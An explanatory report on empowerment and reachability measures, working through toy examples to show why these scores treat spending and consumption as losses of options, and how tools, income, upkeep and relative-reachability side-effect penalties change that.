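# Why empowerment measures count spending and consumption as a loss of options

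## What do empowerment and reachability measure?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that scores a situation by how many different futures an agent (anything that acts) could bring about from there. Reachability measures are closely related, and score a situation by which states of the world the agent can still reach. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 as a general motive for organisms and robots without a particular task, and other researchers have since proposed it as an objective for AI systems that assist people. Both scores usually fall when somebody uses up money, materials or time, whatever the person got in return. The exact definitions, which show why, use the terms state, action, horizon and bit.

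A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment. The modeler chooses what the description includes, and two situations that differ only in something it omits are the same state. An *action* is a move available to the agent, and doing nothing usually counts as one. The agent takes one action per time step. The *horizon*, n, is the number of steps ahead over which one counts futures. A rolling horizon moves with the agent, so with n = 5 those futures are always five steps away. With a fixed deadline, fewer steps remain each time the agent acts.

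A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or three bits. In general, identifying one of k equally likely possibilities takes log₂ k bits, where log₂ k is the power to which 2 must be raised to get k. Each doubling of the possibilities adds one bit. When there is only one possibility, identifying it takes zero bits.

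### The definition

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one utility function (a rule that ranks situations as better or worse) that could serve very different creatures. Sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person, and they proposed that having more of each increases what its owner could do. They summarized their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The condition "everything else being equal" matters because a rule for choosing between otherwise equal situations is much weaker than an objective to maximize outright, and the trouble with spending arises mostly when keeping options open is treated as an objective.

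Counting the available actions would be a poor measure of options. A companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, gives the case of an agent with a hundred different actions that all produce the same perceived result. Such an agent has no control over its world at all. What counts is how far different actions lead to different outcomes, and for this the three turned to the theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal through a channel and a receiver gets something that may differ from it. Let the signal be the agent's sequence of n actions, A, and let the received message be the state n steps later, S. The information that S carries about A is their *mutual information*:

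I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about how something will turn out. For the end state, it is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where the sum runs over the possible end states and p(s) is the probability of each. H(S) is the uncertainty about the end state before learning what the agent did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning its whole sequence of actions. The difference, H(S) − H(S | A), is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the end state.

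This amount depends on how likely the agent is to choose each sequence. An agent that always waits transmits nothing, however much it could do. Klyubin and colleagues therefore took the largest value over every probability distribution p(a) that one could place on the action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*, the most information that a sender can reliably pass through a channel. The n-step empowerment of a state x is then:

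Eₙ(x) = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S), starting from x

No term in the formula refers to what the agent wants. The maximizing distribution is used only to score the state and does not predict behavior, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. It is close to choosing at random among the agent's options, which is rarely a sensible way to pursue anything.

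In the original version of empowerment, the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance, and only the situation at the end counts. That version uses a sensor reading instead of the state, so influence the agent cannot perceive adds nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the person react along the way and score the whole path of states. The easiest version to calculate by hand scores only the end state and assumes the agent perceives the full state.

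*Potential empowerment* is the most influence an agent could have on the future from a given state, whether or not it ever uses that influence. The formula above defines this quantity. *Effective empowerment* is the influence that the agent's actual behavior has on the future. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Scaling Empowered Agents* to separate the quality of a state from the quality of a set of behaviors.

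### Counting end states

In a world without chance the formula collapses to a count. If every sequence of actions leads to exactly one end state, then anyone who knows the sequence knows the end state, and H(S | A) is zero. Only H(S) remains to be maximized. Entropy over k possible outcomes cannot exceed log₂ k, and it reaches that value when all k are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this by choosing one sequence for each end state within reach and then picking among those sequences with equal probability. So:

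Eₙ(x) = log₂ (number of different states the agent could be in after n steps)

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, gives this derivation, and *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) states the same result as a lemma.

Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move left, right, forward or back, or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell. Left then right ends in the same cell as staying put twice, for example, as do left then forward and forward then left with each other. The 25 sequences reach only 13 different cells (the starting cell, its 4 neighbors and the 8 cells two moves away), which gives about 3.70 bits. In n steps the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

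| Steps ahead (n) | Action sequences | Different end cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |

The choice of what to include in the state can change the score as much as the agent's abilities can. When Klyubin and colleagues put an immovable box on the grid, it got in the agent's way and lowered five-step empowerment in nearby cells to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised the score near it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the end state now included the box's position as well as the agent's. When they removed the box's position from what the agent perceives, the score returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box.

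A longer horizon adds end states only until the agent can reach all of them. In a maze of 10 × 10 cells from the same paper, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits across cells. With a horizon of 100 steps, as Salge and colleagues observe, the agent could get from any cell to any other. Every cell then scores log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, so empowerment no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

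When actions have random outcomes, counting the reachable end states no longer gives the empowerment. A sequence of actions can then lead to several end states, so H(S | A) is no longer zero, and one has to find the maximum numerically, usually with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. For example, a lamp might have one button for on and another for off. If the buttons work reliably, there are two end states and the agent has one bit of empowerment. If each button produces the wrong result one time in ten, the agent can still end up in either state, but the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits. If each is wrong half the time, the choice of button makes no difference and the capacity is zero. A state that the agent might end up in by chance therefore counts for less than one it can reliably bring about.

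### The reachable set

The *reachable set* Rₙ(x) is the set of all states in which the agent could be n steps after x, and R(x) is the same set with no limit on the number of steps. In a world without chance, Eₙ(x) is log₂ of the size of Rₙ(x), so empowerment and the size of the reachable set rank states in the same order. This is why Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, write that empowerment in such worlds basically reduces to a measure of mobility or reachability.

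The reachable set shows which states a person can reach as well as how many. The number of bits depends only on how many there are, so two sets of equal size get the same number even if one contains everything the person cares about and the other contains none of it.

The unlimited set R(x) also differs from the n-step set in that it shrinks only when the agent does something it cannot undo, such as passing through a door that locks behind it. An agent that walks from the middle of a maze into a dead end has fewer cells within five steps, so its five-step empowerment falls, but R(x) stays the same because the agent can walk back out. Relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they are from a baseline state, belongs to the same family.

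### Helpers that maximize a person's empowerment

Empowerment began as a motive for an agent's own behavior, but one agent can also act to preserve or expand another's options. A *helper* is an AI agent whose objective is a person's empowerment rather than its own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the idea to work from the 2010s, including a 2017 proposal by Salge and Polani to replace Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with three heuristics, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. Later researchers built learning algorithms from the idea.

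A helper that increases a person's empowerment is attractive because it does not need to know what the person wants. The more common approach is for the helper to infer a goal from the person's behavior and work towards it. This goes wrong when the person acts in ways the helper's model does not allow for, or when the real goal is not among the candidates the helper considers. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person heading for C. A robot that guesses the goal may open B by mistake. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C, so the person can go through C without the robot having to identify it as the goal. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

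Du and colleagues train their helper by reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the reward is the sum of two parts:

reward = general reward + c × (the person's empowerment in the current state)

The general reward covers matters that have nothing to do with the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the second part. The helper maximizes the expected discounted sum of these rewards over time, which means that a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ times its value, for some number γ between 0 and 1. Take away the general reward, and a helper in its pure form maximizes the expected value of:

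E(x₀) + γ E(x₁) + γ² E(x₂) + …

Here x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive states, and E is the person's n-step empowerment in each of them. Ji and colleagues use the same kind of sum for an agent that maximizes its own empowerment. How far ahead the helper looks depends on n, which sets how far into the future each term measures the person's options, and on γ, which sets how much weight later terms get. Because every step contributes a term, a lasting loss of options lowers the helper's total again at each later step.

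In one test by Du and colleagues, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, shut in by four blocks too heavy to move, and tried to reach a goal. A helper could move the blocks but could not see the goal. Over 100 trials with random goals, a helper that treated every cell as a possible goal and guessed from the person's movements succeeded half the time. When it failed, it tended to put a block on the cell the person was trying to enter. A helper that maximized empowerment, which it estimated by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, succeeded in every trial. It took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for the goal-guessing helper when that helper had only two candidate goals, including the true one, and also succeeded every time. So the case for empowerment is strongest where the helper has little chance of working out the goal.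 However, nothing on this grid runs out, because the helper can always move a block again and the person never has to give anything up to reach the goal.

### The log store

The *log store* is a toy example of spending, made up for this report. A person holds m logs and at each step either burns one, leaving m − 1, or waits, leaving m. Once the store is empty, both actions leave it at zero. No action adds a log and no outcome depends on chance, so the counting rule applies without adjustment.

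The state consists only of the number of logs left. The warmth of the fire is gone by the next step and isn't part of the state. Burning a log here is therefore *consumption*, which means using something up for its own sake and leaving nothing that widens later choices. Using a log to make something that does widen later choices, such as a tool handle, would be *investment*, but the person can't do that in this simplest version of the store.

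## Why does using something up shrink the set of reachable futures?

In the log store, burning a log is a one-way move, because no later action puts the log back. Every one-way move lowers the score if the score doesn't limit the number of steps and the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The proof also assumes that the state includes everything that affects what can happen next.

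### The nesting argument

Suppose a person goes from state x to state y. Every state they can reach from y was also reachable from x, by going through y. So every state in R(y) is also in R(x). Along any path, the reachable set can stay the same or shrink, but it cannot grow.

The set shrinks exactly when the person can't get back to x. If some sequence of actions leads from y back to x, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two sets are equal. If no sequence leads back, R(y) doesn't contain x, but R(x) does, because the person can reach x from x by taking no steps. R(y) is then smaller by at least one state, and if the number of states is finite, the score in bits is lower too.

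The result holds regardless of what the person got at y, because the proof never refers to it. For example, a person with a coin in a bookshop can end up with the coin or with a book. Buying the book brings about one of these futures and closes off the other. The book may open up further futures, but the person could already reach those while holding the coin, by buying the book. The unlimited score before the purchase therefore already included everything the purchase could lead to.

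Getting back to x means returning to a state that matches x in every respect the description includes. Buying the book is therefore a one-way move if the shop refunds only half the price, but not if it refunds the full price.

### Burning the logs

A person with m logs and n steps can burn any number of logs from zero up to m or n, whichever is smaller. Each number leaves a different stock, so there are min(m, n) + 1 end states, and the empowerment of the store is:

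Eₙ(m) = log₂(min(m, n) + 1)

With three logs and three steps, there are eight sequences of burning and waiting but only four end states. One sequence leaves three logs, three leave two, three leave one, and one leaves none. Choosing among the eight sequences with equal probability would transmit about 1.81 bits, because one or two logs would each be left three times as often as none or three. The definition takes the maximum over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. That maximum is reached when each end state has a probability of one quarter, so the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

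Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, make the same point with a world of three states and two actions. One state is a dead end, where both actions have the same result. Many of the 32 possible five-step sequences end there, so weighting all sequences equally distorts the measure of the agent's control. Taking the maximum over possible weightings avoids this by giving no weight to sequences that merely duplicate an outcome. The dead end scores zero at every horizon, as does an empty log store, because the agent's choice of actions makes no difference to the outcome.

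As the person burns the logs one by one, the score goes from 2 bits to 1.585, then 1, then 0. Burning one log when m remain lowers the score by log₂((m + 1)/m) bits, which is 0.415 bits for the first of three logs, 0.585 for the second and 1 for the last. The last log lowers it the most because burning it removes the only choice left. These figures are the same under a rolling horizon and an unlimited one, since three steps are enough to reach every state of the store. With more logs than steps, burning one would not lower the n-step score, so the measured loss depends on the choice of n.

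Burning a log loses the same number of bits in a larger world, provided that the rest of the world does not depend on the log. If the store is next to a maze of 100 cells in which the person can walk freely, and there is no limit on steps, then 4 × 100 states are reachable before the first burning and 3 × 100 after it. The ratio is still 4 to 3, so the loss is still 0.415 bits.

### Carving something that lasts

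One might expect the score to fall more when a person consumes something than when they buy something durable, because consumption leaves nothing behind. Suppose the person can't burn logs but can carve each one into a bowl or a spoon, one log per step, and the bowls and spoons last forever. The state is now the number of logs, bowls and spoons. Starting with three logs, the person can reach any combination that adds up to three. There are ten of these, so the score is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

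Once the person carves one bowl, the four mixtures without a bowl are out of reach. Six remain, so the score falls by 0.74 bits to 2.58 bits, even though the person now has a bowl that will never wear out.

| Logs left | End states if the person can only burn | Bits | End states if the person can only carve | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.585 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.585 |
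| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A person with three bowls and no logs scores zero on empowerment, the same as a person with neither.

If logs can be either burned or carved, each one can stay a log, become a bowl, become a spoon or be burned, which gives 20 possible end states for three logs. Burning one log leaves 10 of them, and so does carving one, so either action lowers the score by exactly 1 bit. This assumes that no action in the model requires the bowl. An object that makes new actions possible, such as a tool, can change the count.

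### Money

The carving example also works for money if coins replace the logs and the bowl and spoon become two goods that cost one coin each. Three coins give 10 possible mixtures of coins and goods, and one purchase reduces them to 6. More coins mean more end states, so the formula rewards saving and penalizes spending.

The loss also depends on how many other goods are for sale. With m coins and g different goods at one coin each, a purchase lowers empowerment by log₂((m + g)/m) bits, given enough steps to spend everything. For a person with three coins, the first purchase lowers it by 0.74 bits in a shop with two goods and by 2.12 bits in a shop with ten, even if they buy the same thing in both. This loss resembles opportunity cost, but opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up, while empowerment counts every alternative given up, including those the person would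 never have considered.

In these calculations, having a coin left over counts as a distinct future. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) instead treats money as a limit on what an agent can do. Each action has a cost, the agent starts with a budget, and a sequence of actions is feasible if its total cost is within that budget. *Feasible empowerment* is the channel capacity calculated over only the feasible sequences. The received message can be a chosen aspect of the world that leaves out the budget, such as the agent's position.

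A person on an endless tram line can ride one stop in either direction for a coin or wait for free, and the horizon is three steps. With three coins, the person can end up at any of 7 stops, which gives a score of 2.81 bits. With two coins there are 5 reachable stops (2.32 bits), with one coin 3 (1.585 bits), and with none only the current stop (0 bits). Starting from three coins, each ride lowers the score, even though the end state includes only the person's position, not their coins. A fourth coin would not raise the score, because the person can spend at most three coins in three steps.

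The same holds in general, whether or not outcomes are random. A smaller budget rules out some sequences and adds none, and a maximum over fewer sequences can't be higher. Spending therefore never raises feasible empowerment unless it also changes something else.

Tsiokos checks the cost of a whole sequence against the starting budget, and notes that this can over- or underestimate what is feasible when the budget refills along the way or costs depend on what happens. The definition represents savings well but income poorly, since it excludes, for example, a sequence in which a person with no coins is paid at the first step and spends the wage at the second.

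Tsiokos also ran a small simulation in which an agent on a ring suffers random damage and pays for repairs. Across 64 combinations of damage rate and repair cost, the median two-step score ranged from 2.32 bits to zero. The median covers only states from which the agent can be sure of staying solvent and undamaged. Where no such state exists, Tsiokos sets the score to zero by convention. The zeros therefore reflect the agent's inability to maintain itself, and are weak evidence about how a shrinking budget alone affects the score.

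### Why a rolling horizon can reward getting closer

With a limit of n steps, the nesting argument no longer rules out gains in reachable states. Moving from x to a neighboring state y can bring states within n steps that were n + 1 steps from x. Nesting guarantees only that Rₙ(y) lies inside Rₙ₊₁(x).

Suppose the three logs are at one end of a corridor of three cells. The person can walk in either direction or wait, and can burn a log only when standing in the cell with the store. With a horizon of three steps, the person's score rises on the way to the store:

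| Cells from the store | End states within 3 steps | Bits | End states with no limit | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.58 | 12 | 3.58 |
| 0 | 9 | 3.17 | 12 | 3.58 |

With no limit on steps, the score is the same in every cell, because the person can always walk back. The three-step score rises as the person nears the store, because they can burn more logs within three steps. Burning the first log then reduces the number of end states reachable within three steps from 9 to 8, and the number reachable with no limit from 12 to 9. An agent that maximized the three-step score would walk to the store and stay there without burning anything.

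Gathering things can have the same effect. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) put an agent at the bottom of a hallway in a small grid world. At the top is a key that the agent can pick up and set down, and it needs the key to enter parts of the grid. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment picks up the key and then goes to the middle of the room. Their version of the score looks ahead to a random future time, with nearer times more likely, so it also gives more weight to what is close. Since the agent can put the key back, picking it up adds nothing to the set of places it can reach given unlimited time. It could already reach all of them from the hallway, but they were further away.

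Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on the score. Salge and colleagues point out that the pushable box on the grid makes no difference when the agent cannot reach it within n steps. In a longer corridor, the logs would not affect the three-step score of a person four cells from the store. So a rolling horizon can reward approaching and collecting resources, but using them up once they are within range usually lowers the score again.

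### Time

Time is also a resource that people use up, but a score measured over a rolling horizon does not fall as time passes. If a person with three logs waits, the state stays the same and the horizon again covers the next three steps, so the score is still 2 bits after a hundred steps of waiting. Adding a clock to the state description would not change this, because all sequences of n steps end at the same clock reading, leaving the number of different end states unchanged.

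The nesting argument applies again when the deadline is fixed. Suppose the person has h steps left and moves from x to y, leaving h − 1. Any state the person can reach from y in h − 1 steps was also reachable from x in h steps. So no action can raise the score, including walking towards resources and gathering them.

Waiting can also lower the score. With three logs and three steps left, the person could finish with any number of logs from zero to three. After one step of waiting, there is no longer time to burn all three, so finishing with none is no longer possible and the score falls from 2 bits to 1.585. Burning a log at that step would have lowered the score by the same amount. When there is plenty of time, waiting may not lower the score. Someone with one log and three steps left can wait once and still finish with either one log or none. At the deadline only one state is reachable,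 so the score is zero whether or not the person burned any logs.

If the state includes the clock, and the count covers every state reachable from now through the deadline, then every step reduces the count. Nobody can return to an earlier clock reading, so waiting is as irreversible as burning something.

A description that includes the past can also have the opposite effect. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that perceives every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions leads to a different end state, so the n-step score is the same everywhere. In the log store it would be 3 bits over three steps whether the store was full or empty, because trying to burn a log and waiting would leave different records even when there was nothing to burn. With a rolling horizon, burning a log would therefore not lower the score. How much using something up lowers the score depends on the description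 of the state as well as on the horizon.

### Where the proof stops: chance

When chance plays a part, a step that the person can't undo may raise the score. Suppose a coin toss tonight will settle the wiring of a lamp with two buttons. If the coin lands heads, the left button will turn the lamp on and the right button will turn it off, and if it lands tails, they will do the reverse. Tomorrow the person presses one button.

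Before the toss, the open-loop score, which assumes the person fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, is 0 bits. Whichever button the person chooses, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off. After the toss, the wiring is part of the state and each button has a definite effect, so the score rises to 1 bit even though the toss cannot be undone.

The nesting argument still holds. Before the toss both wirings were possible and afterwards only one is, so the set of possible states did shrink. The score rose because, in a world with chance, it no longer equals the logarithm of the number of possible states. Csaky states that the two are equal only if the starting point fixes all the noise that will affect the outcome, as well as the physical state. If the description of tonight's state included how the coin will land, the lamp would score 1 bit both before and after the toss.

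Uncertainty about the present state can also lower the score. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If the agent knows where it is, its one-step score is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, its score is zero because it cannot tell where any move will lead. In their earlier survey, Salge and colleagues state that, in general, more information about the state of the world can on average raise empowerment or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. In a world with chance, nesting alone therefore does not prove that a purchase lowers the score, because the purchase may also resolve some uncertainty.

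Much of this exception comes from making the person commit in advance. If the person can look at the wiring before pressing a button, they can plan tonight to turn the lamp on, or to turn it off, however it is wired. The score is then 1 bit both before and after the toss. Salge and colleagues expected that letting agents react this way would make little difference in most scenarios, but for the lamp it removes the rise in the score.

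The score can be lower before a chance event than after it, even when the person can react to the result. Suppose chance picks one of three states with equal probability. The first lets the person reach outcome 1 or 2, the second 1 or 3, and the third 2 or 3. After the draw, the score is 1 bit in every case. Before the draw, it is only two-thirds of a bit, even for a person who can react, because the final outcome alone does not show which state it came from.

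The gap closes if the score counts the whole path of states, as in the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use. Before the draw, the person can plan the most informative set of choices for each state that chance might pick. Because the path shows which state was drawn, these plans together transmit the average of the scores that would follow the draw. The score before the draw must therefore be at least that high. With a fixed deadline and this version of the measure, a lucky draw can still raise the score, but the expected score after any step is never higher than the score before it.

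## When does the measure count spending as harmless or as a gain?

In the log store, burning a log gives the person nothing they can use later, no new logs arrive, and the person does not need a fire to stay alive. Real spending often differs on one of these points. Someone may turn a log into a tool, live beside a forest that supplies more logs, or have to use something up to survive. Any of these differences can make spending harmless or even raise the score.

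### Tools

In the version of the log store where the person carves logs into bowls and spoons, one log per step, suppose they can also use a step to turn one log into a saw. With the saw, they can carve up to two logs per step. They have no use for a second saw, so the model doesn't include making one.

With three logs and a horizon of one step, the person can wait, carve a bowl, carve a spoon or make the saw. That is four end states, or 2 bits. After making the saw, they have two logs left. In the next step they can carve neither log, one log (into a bowl or a spoon) or both (into two bowls, two spoons or one of each). That is six end states, or 2.585 bits, so using a log to make the saw raises the score by 0.585 bits. Carving a bowl instead would leave the score at 2 bits, because the person would still have the same four choices.

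The gain depends on having enough logs left to use the saw on. A person with two logs also has four end states, but making the saw leaves them with one log and three end states, so the score falls to 1.585 bits. If they start with one log, making the saw lowers the score to zero. The gain also depends on the short horizon, because with a longer one, the score before making the saw already includes what the person could do with it.

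Salge and colleagues observed this kind of investment in a block world modeled on the game Minecraft. A stream of lava divided the world, and an agent started on the smaller side. At each turn it chose the action that led to the highest 15-step score, which it estimated by trying 1,000 random action sequences and counting the different places where they ended. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side, though nobody had given it that goal. Picking up the block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach.

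The highest-scoring place can also change once an agent has a tool. In a world with a key and a door, Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found that scores were highest around the key until the agent collected it, and near the door afterwards. An agent that follows the score therefore takes the key to the door, where it is useful.

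### Income

Suppose the store is next to a forest. At each step the person can burn a log, wait or gather one log, and the store has no upper limit. This example leaves out carving and the saw. Over three steps, a person who starts with three logs can end up with any number from zero to six, which is seven end states, or 2.81 bits. A person who starts with ten logs can end up with seven to thirteen, which is also seven end states. A person who starts with two logs can end up with zero to five, which is six end states, or 2.58 bits.

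| Logs in the store | End states without a forest | Bits | End states with a forest | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.585 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2.81 |

With or without the forest, burning a log doesn't lower the score as long as at least three remain. Without the forest, someone who starts with ten logs can burn seven without lowering the score, but burning each of the last three lowers it. With the forest, they can alternate between burning and gathering for as long as they like without going below three logs. The forest also reduces the loss from running low. Burning the last log lowers the score by 0.32 bits instead of 1 bit, and leaves the person with 2 bits instead of none.

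The same figures apply to a person with a steady wage if the logs are coins and gathering is a day's paid work. Over a three-day horizon, savings beyond three days' spending don't raise the score, so spending the excess doesn't lower it.

The forest also makes burning a log reversible. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, treat a change as irreversible in proportion to the time and energy it takes to undo. A person beside the forest can replace a burned log in one step, but without the forest they can't replace it. If there is no limit on steps, the person beside the forest can get back to any number of logs, so burning one does not shrink the reachable set.

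Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment that builds this distinction into the score. It counts only the end states from which the agent could return to where it started. Beside the forest, all seven end states qualify. Without the forest, only the state with the store untouched qualifies, so the score is zero however many logs there are. Burning a log then doesn't lower the score, but the variant also gives the agent no reason to save any.

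If the store has an upper limit, burning a log can raise the score. Suppose it holds at most six logs. A person with a full store can end up with three to six logs, which is four end states, or 2 bits. After burning one, they have room to gather again and can end up with two to six, which is five end states, or 2.32 bits. The score is highest at three logs, halfway between empty and full.

### Upkeep

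A hungry person who eats their last loaf uses it up as completely as if they had burned it. But if they would otherwise die, keeping the loaf would leave them with less empowerment. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe death as a terminal state, in which the agent stays in the same state whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero.

Suppose the person beside the forest has three logs and one loaf, and will die at this step unless they eat. Suppose also that eating takes the whole step and keeps them alive beyond the three-step horizon, and that the model treats death as a single state, whatever the person leaves behind. Every plan that starts with something other than eating ends in that state. A plan that starts with eating leaves two steps for burning and gathering, after which the person has anything from one to five logs. Including death, there are six possible end states, or 2.58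 bits. Once they have eaten, they can use all three steps for burning and gathering, and the score is 2.81 bits, the same as for anyone with three logs beside a forest. Eating has raised the score by 0.22 bits, while not eating would have reduced it to zero.

Eating the same loaf is consumption if the person is in no danger. Before eating it, they could end up with the loaf and zero to six logs, or without it and one to five logs. That is twelve end states, or 3.58 bits. Eating the loaf leaves seven, so the score falls by about 0.78 bits.

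The hungry person's gain from eating also depends on how the model represents death. If the state records how many logs a dead person leaves, death has three possible outcomes, because the person could burn a log, gather one or wait at the fatal step. The score before eating is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and eating lowers it to 2.81 bits. An agent that compares its possible next states would still eat, since every alternative scores zero, but its score before eating includes futures it would never choose. Salge and colleagues found a similar effect in an agent that could dig but not climb. It usually stayed on the surface because it could not have climbed out of a hole, yet its score counted most of the places underground.

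In another of their experiments, lava spread across the whole world and killed any agent next to it. The agents had no instruction to stay alive, but none died in about 50 trials. Their most common response was to put down a block and stand on it, and sometimes an agent then stayed on that single block and did nothing. It had lost almost all of its mobility, but otherwise it would have died and lost all of it. Ji and colleagues likewise found that agents trained to maximize their own empowerment in the game Crafter learned to avoid or kill enemies. Eating to survive follows the same logic, although experiments with food and energy test it more directly.

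### Cannell's conversion argument

Many purchases are neither tools nor necessities. One defense of empowerment is that most of these purchases are still not losses. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) defends human empowerment as an objective for AI. Commenters objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. One gave the example of tourists who take a submarine trip deep into the ocean.

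Cannell replied that most apparent spending of empowerment is "conversion between types of empowerment". Money spent on an evening with friends mostly turns financial empowerment into social empowerment. The submarine trip buys knowledge and a good story to tell. The essay's reason for counting friendship is that much of anyone's ability to control the future depends on other people.

Whether the score reflects such a conversion depends on what the state description includes.

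Suppose a person has three logs and a horizon of one step. A neighbor is holding a bonfire, tonight only, and each guest brings a log. The person can go, or stay home and carve a bowl, carve a spoon or wait. These choices lead to four end states, or 2 bits. If they go, they will have two logs left, and tomorrow they can wait, carve a bowl, carve a spoon, and do whatever else the new friendship allows.

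| What the state records about the evening | End states afterwards | Bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1.585 | −0.415 |
| A friendship that makes no new action possible | 3 | 1.585 | −0.415 |
| A friendship that the person can break off | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A friendship in which the neighbor helps to carve a second log each step | 6 | 2.58 | +0.585 |

Suppose a person burns a log and gains a friendship. If the state leaves out the friendship, the measure counts only the lost log. Including the friendship adds nothing to the count if it is the same in every end state. If the person can end the friendship, the loss disappears, but only because losing the friend has become one of their options. The score rises only if the friend makes new things possible, and the friend then counts exactly as much as a saw that adds as many options.

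So Cannell's reply works for some friendships, but it counts only the choices they add. It also works less well over long horizons, which Cannell mainly has in mind. With no limit on steps, going to the bonfire cannot raise the score, however useful the neighbor turns out to be, for the same reason that buying the book could not.

Knowledge is a better case for the reply, provided the score reflects what the person knows. A map is worth 2 bits to someone lost on the endless grid. However, Salge and colleagues note that scoring an agent with perfect information about the world amounts to scoring it from outside. A helper that knows where the person is and uses its own knowledge in the calculation would score them at 2 bits even before they bought the map. The purchase would then count only as the loss of a coin.

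A purchase can add bits without giving the person anything worth having. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a helper maximizing empowerment can prefer to give a person broad influence over things that matter to none of their goals, even when the alternative would let the person achieve every goal they might have. In the bonfire example, suppose the person could exchange the log for a dial with eight positions that does nothing. Afterwards they could wait, carve a bowl, carve a spoon or turn the dial to one of seven other positions. Those ten end states amount to 3.32 bits, so the useless dial scores higher than the helpful neighbor.

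A measure can also count using something up as harmless when its description of the world leaves that thing out. In the block world, each agent's score counted only the agent's own location. For an agent that could fly, blocks were therefore only obstacles, and it usually dug down and destroyed the blocks it removed. If the score had also counted where the blocks were, or how many were left, destroying one could have lowered it.

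Cannell accepts that some spending is not conversion, and gives the example of an expensive meal eaten at home alone. Part of any meal is upkeep, but a cheap meal would provide that. Suppose a hungry person has three coins and a shop sells two other goods at one coin each. A one-coin meal leaves two coins, which the person can save or spend in six ways, for a score of 2.58 bits. A three-coin meal leaves none, for a score of zero. Starving to death also scores zero in this model, because a living person with no coins has no more choices than a dead one. Adding the memory of the meal to the model would not raise the score, because the memory would be the same in every future.

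Cannell adds that the exception will matter less to posthumans, who could have almost any pleasure at any time for free. As in the forest example, their supply would never run low. But for a person whose money can run out, investment can raise the score and upkeep can stop it from collapsing, while pure consumption lowers it as soon as supplies are short, however enjoyable it is.

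## Do penalties for lost reachability also punish consumption?

AI safety researchers have also used reachability to define a penalty that designers subtract from an agent's reward. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a penalty to discourage side effects, the disruptions that an agent causes without needing to. In the paper's example, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The designer's reward covers the box but not the vase, so the robot walks into the vase and breaks it. A penalty for making states unreachable protects the vase without the designer having to mention it. But burning a log also makes a state unreachable, so the penalty applies to consumption too. The size of the penalty, and whose consumption it covers, depend on the exact formula and the baseline.

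### The penalty and its baselines

The *reachability function* R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. (It takes two states, unlike the reachable set R(x).) Without discounting, it is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y from x. In a world without chance, it is 1 if y is in R(x) and 0 otherwise. With discounting, a state N steps away has a reachability of γᴺ, for some γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81.

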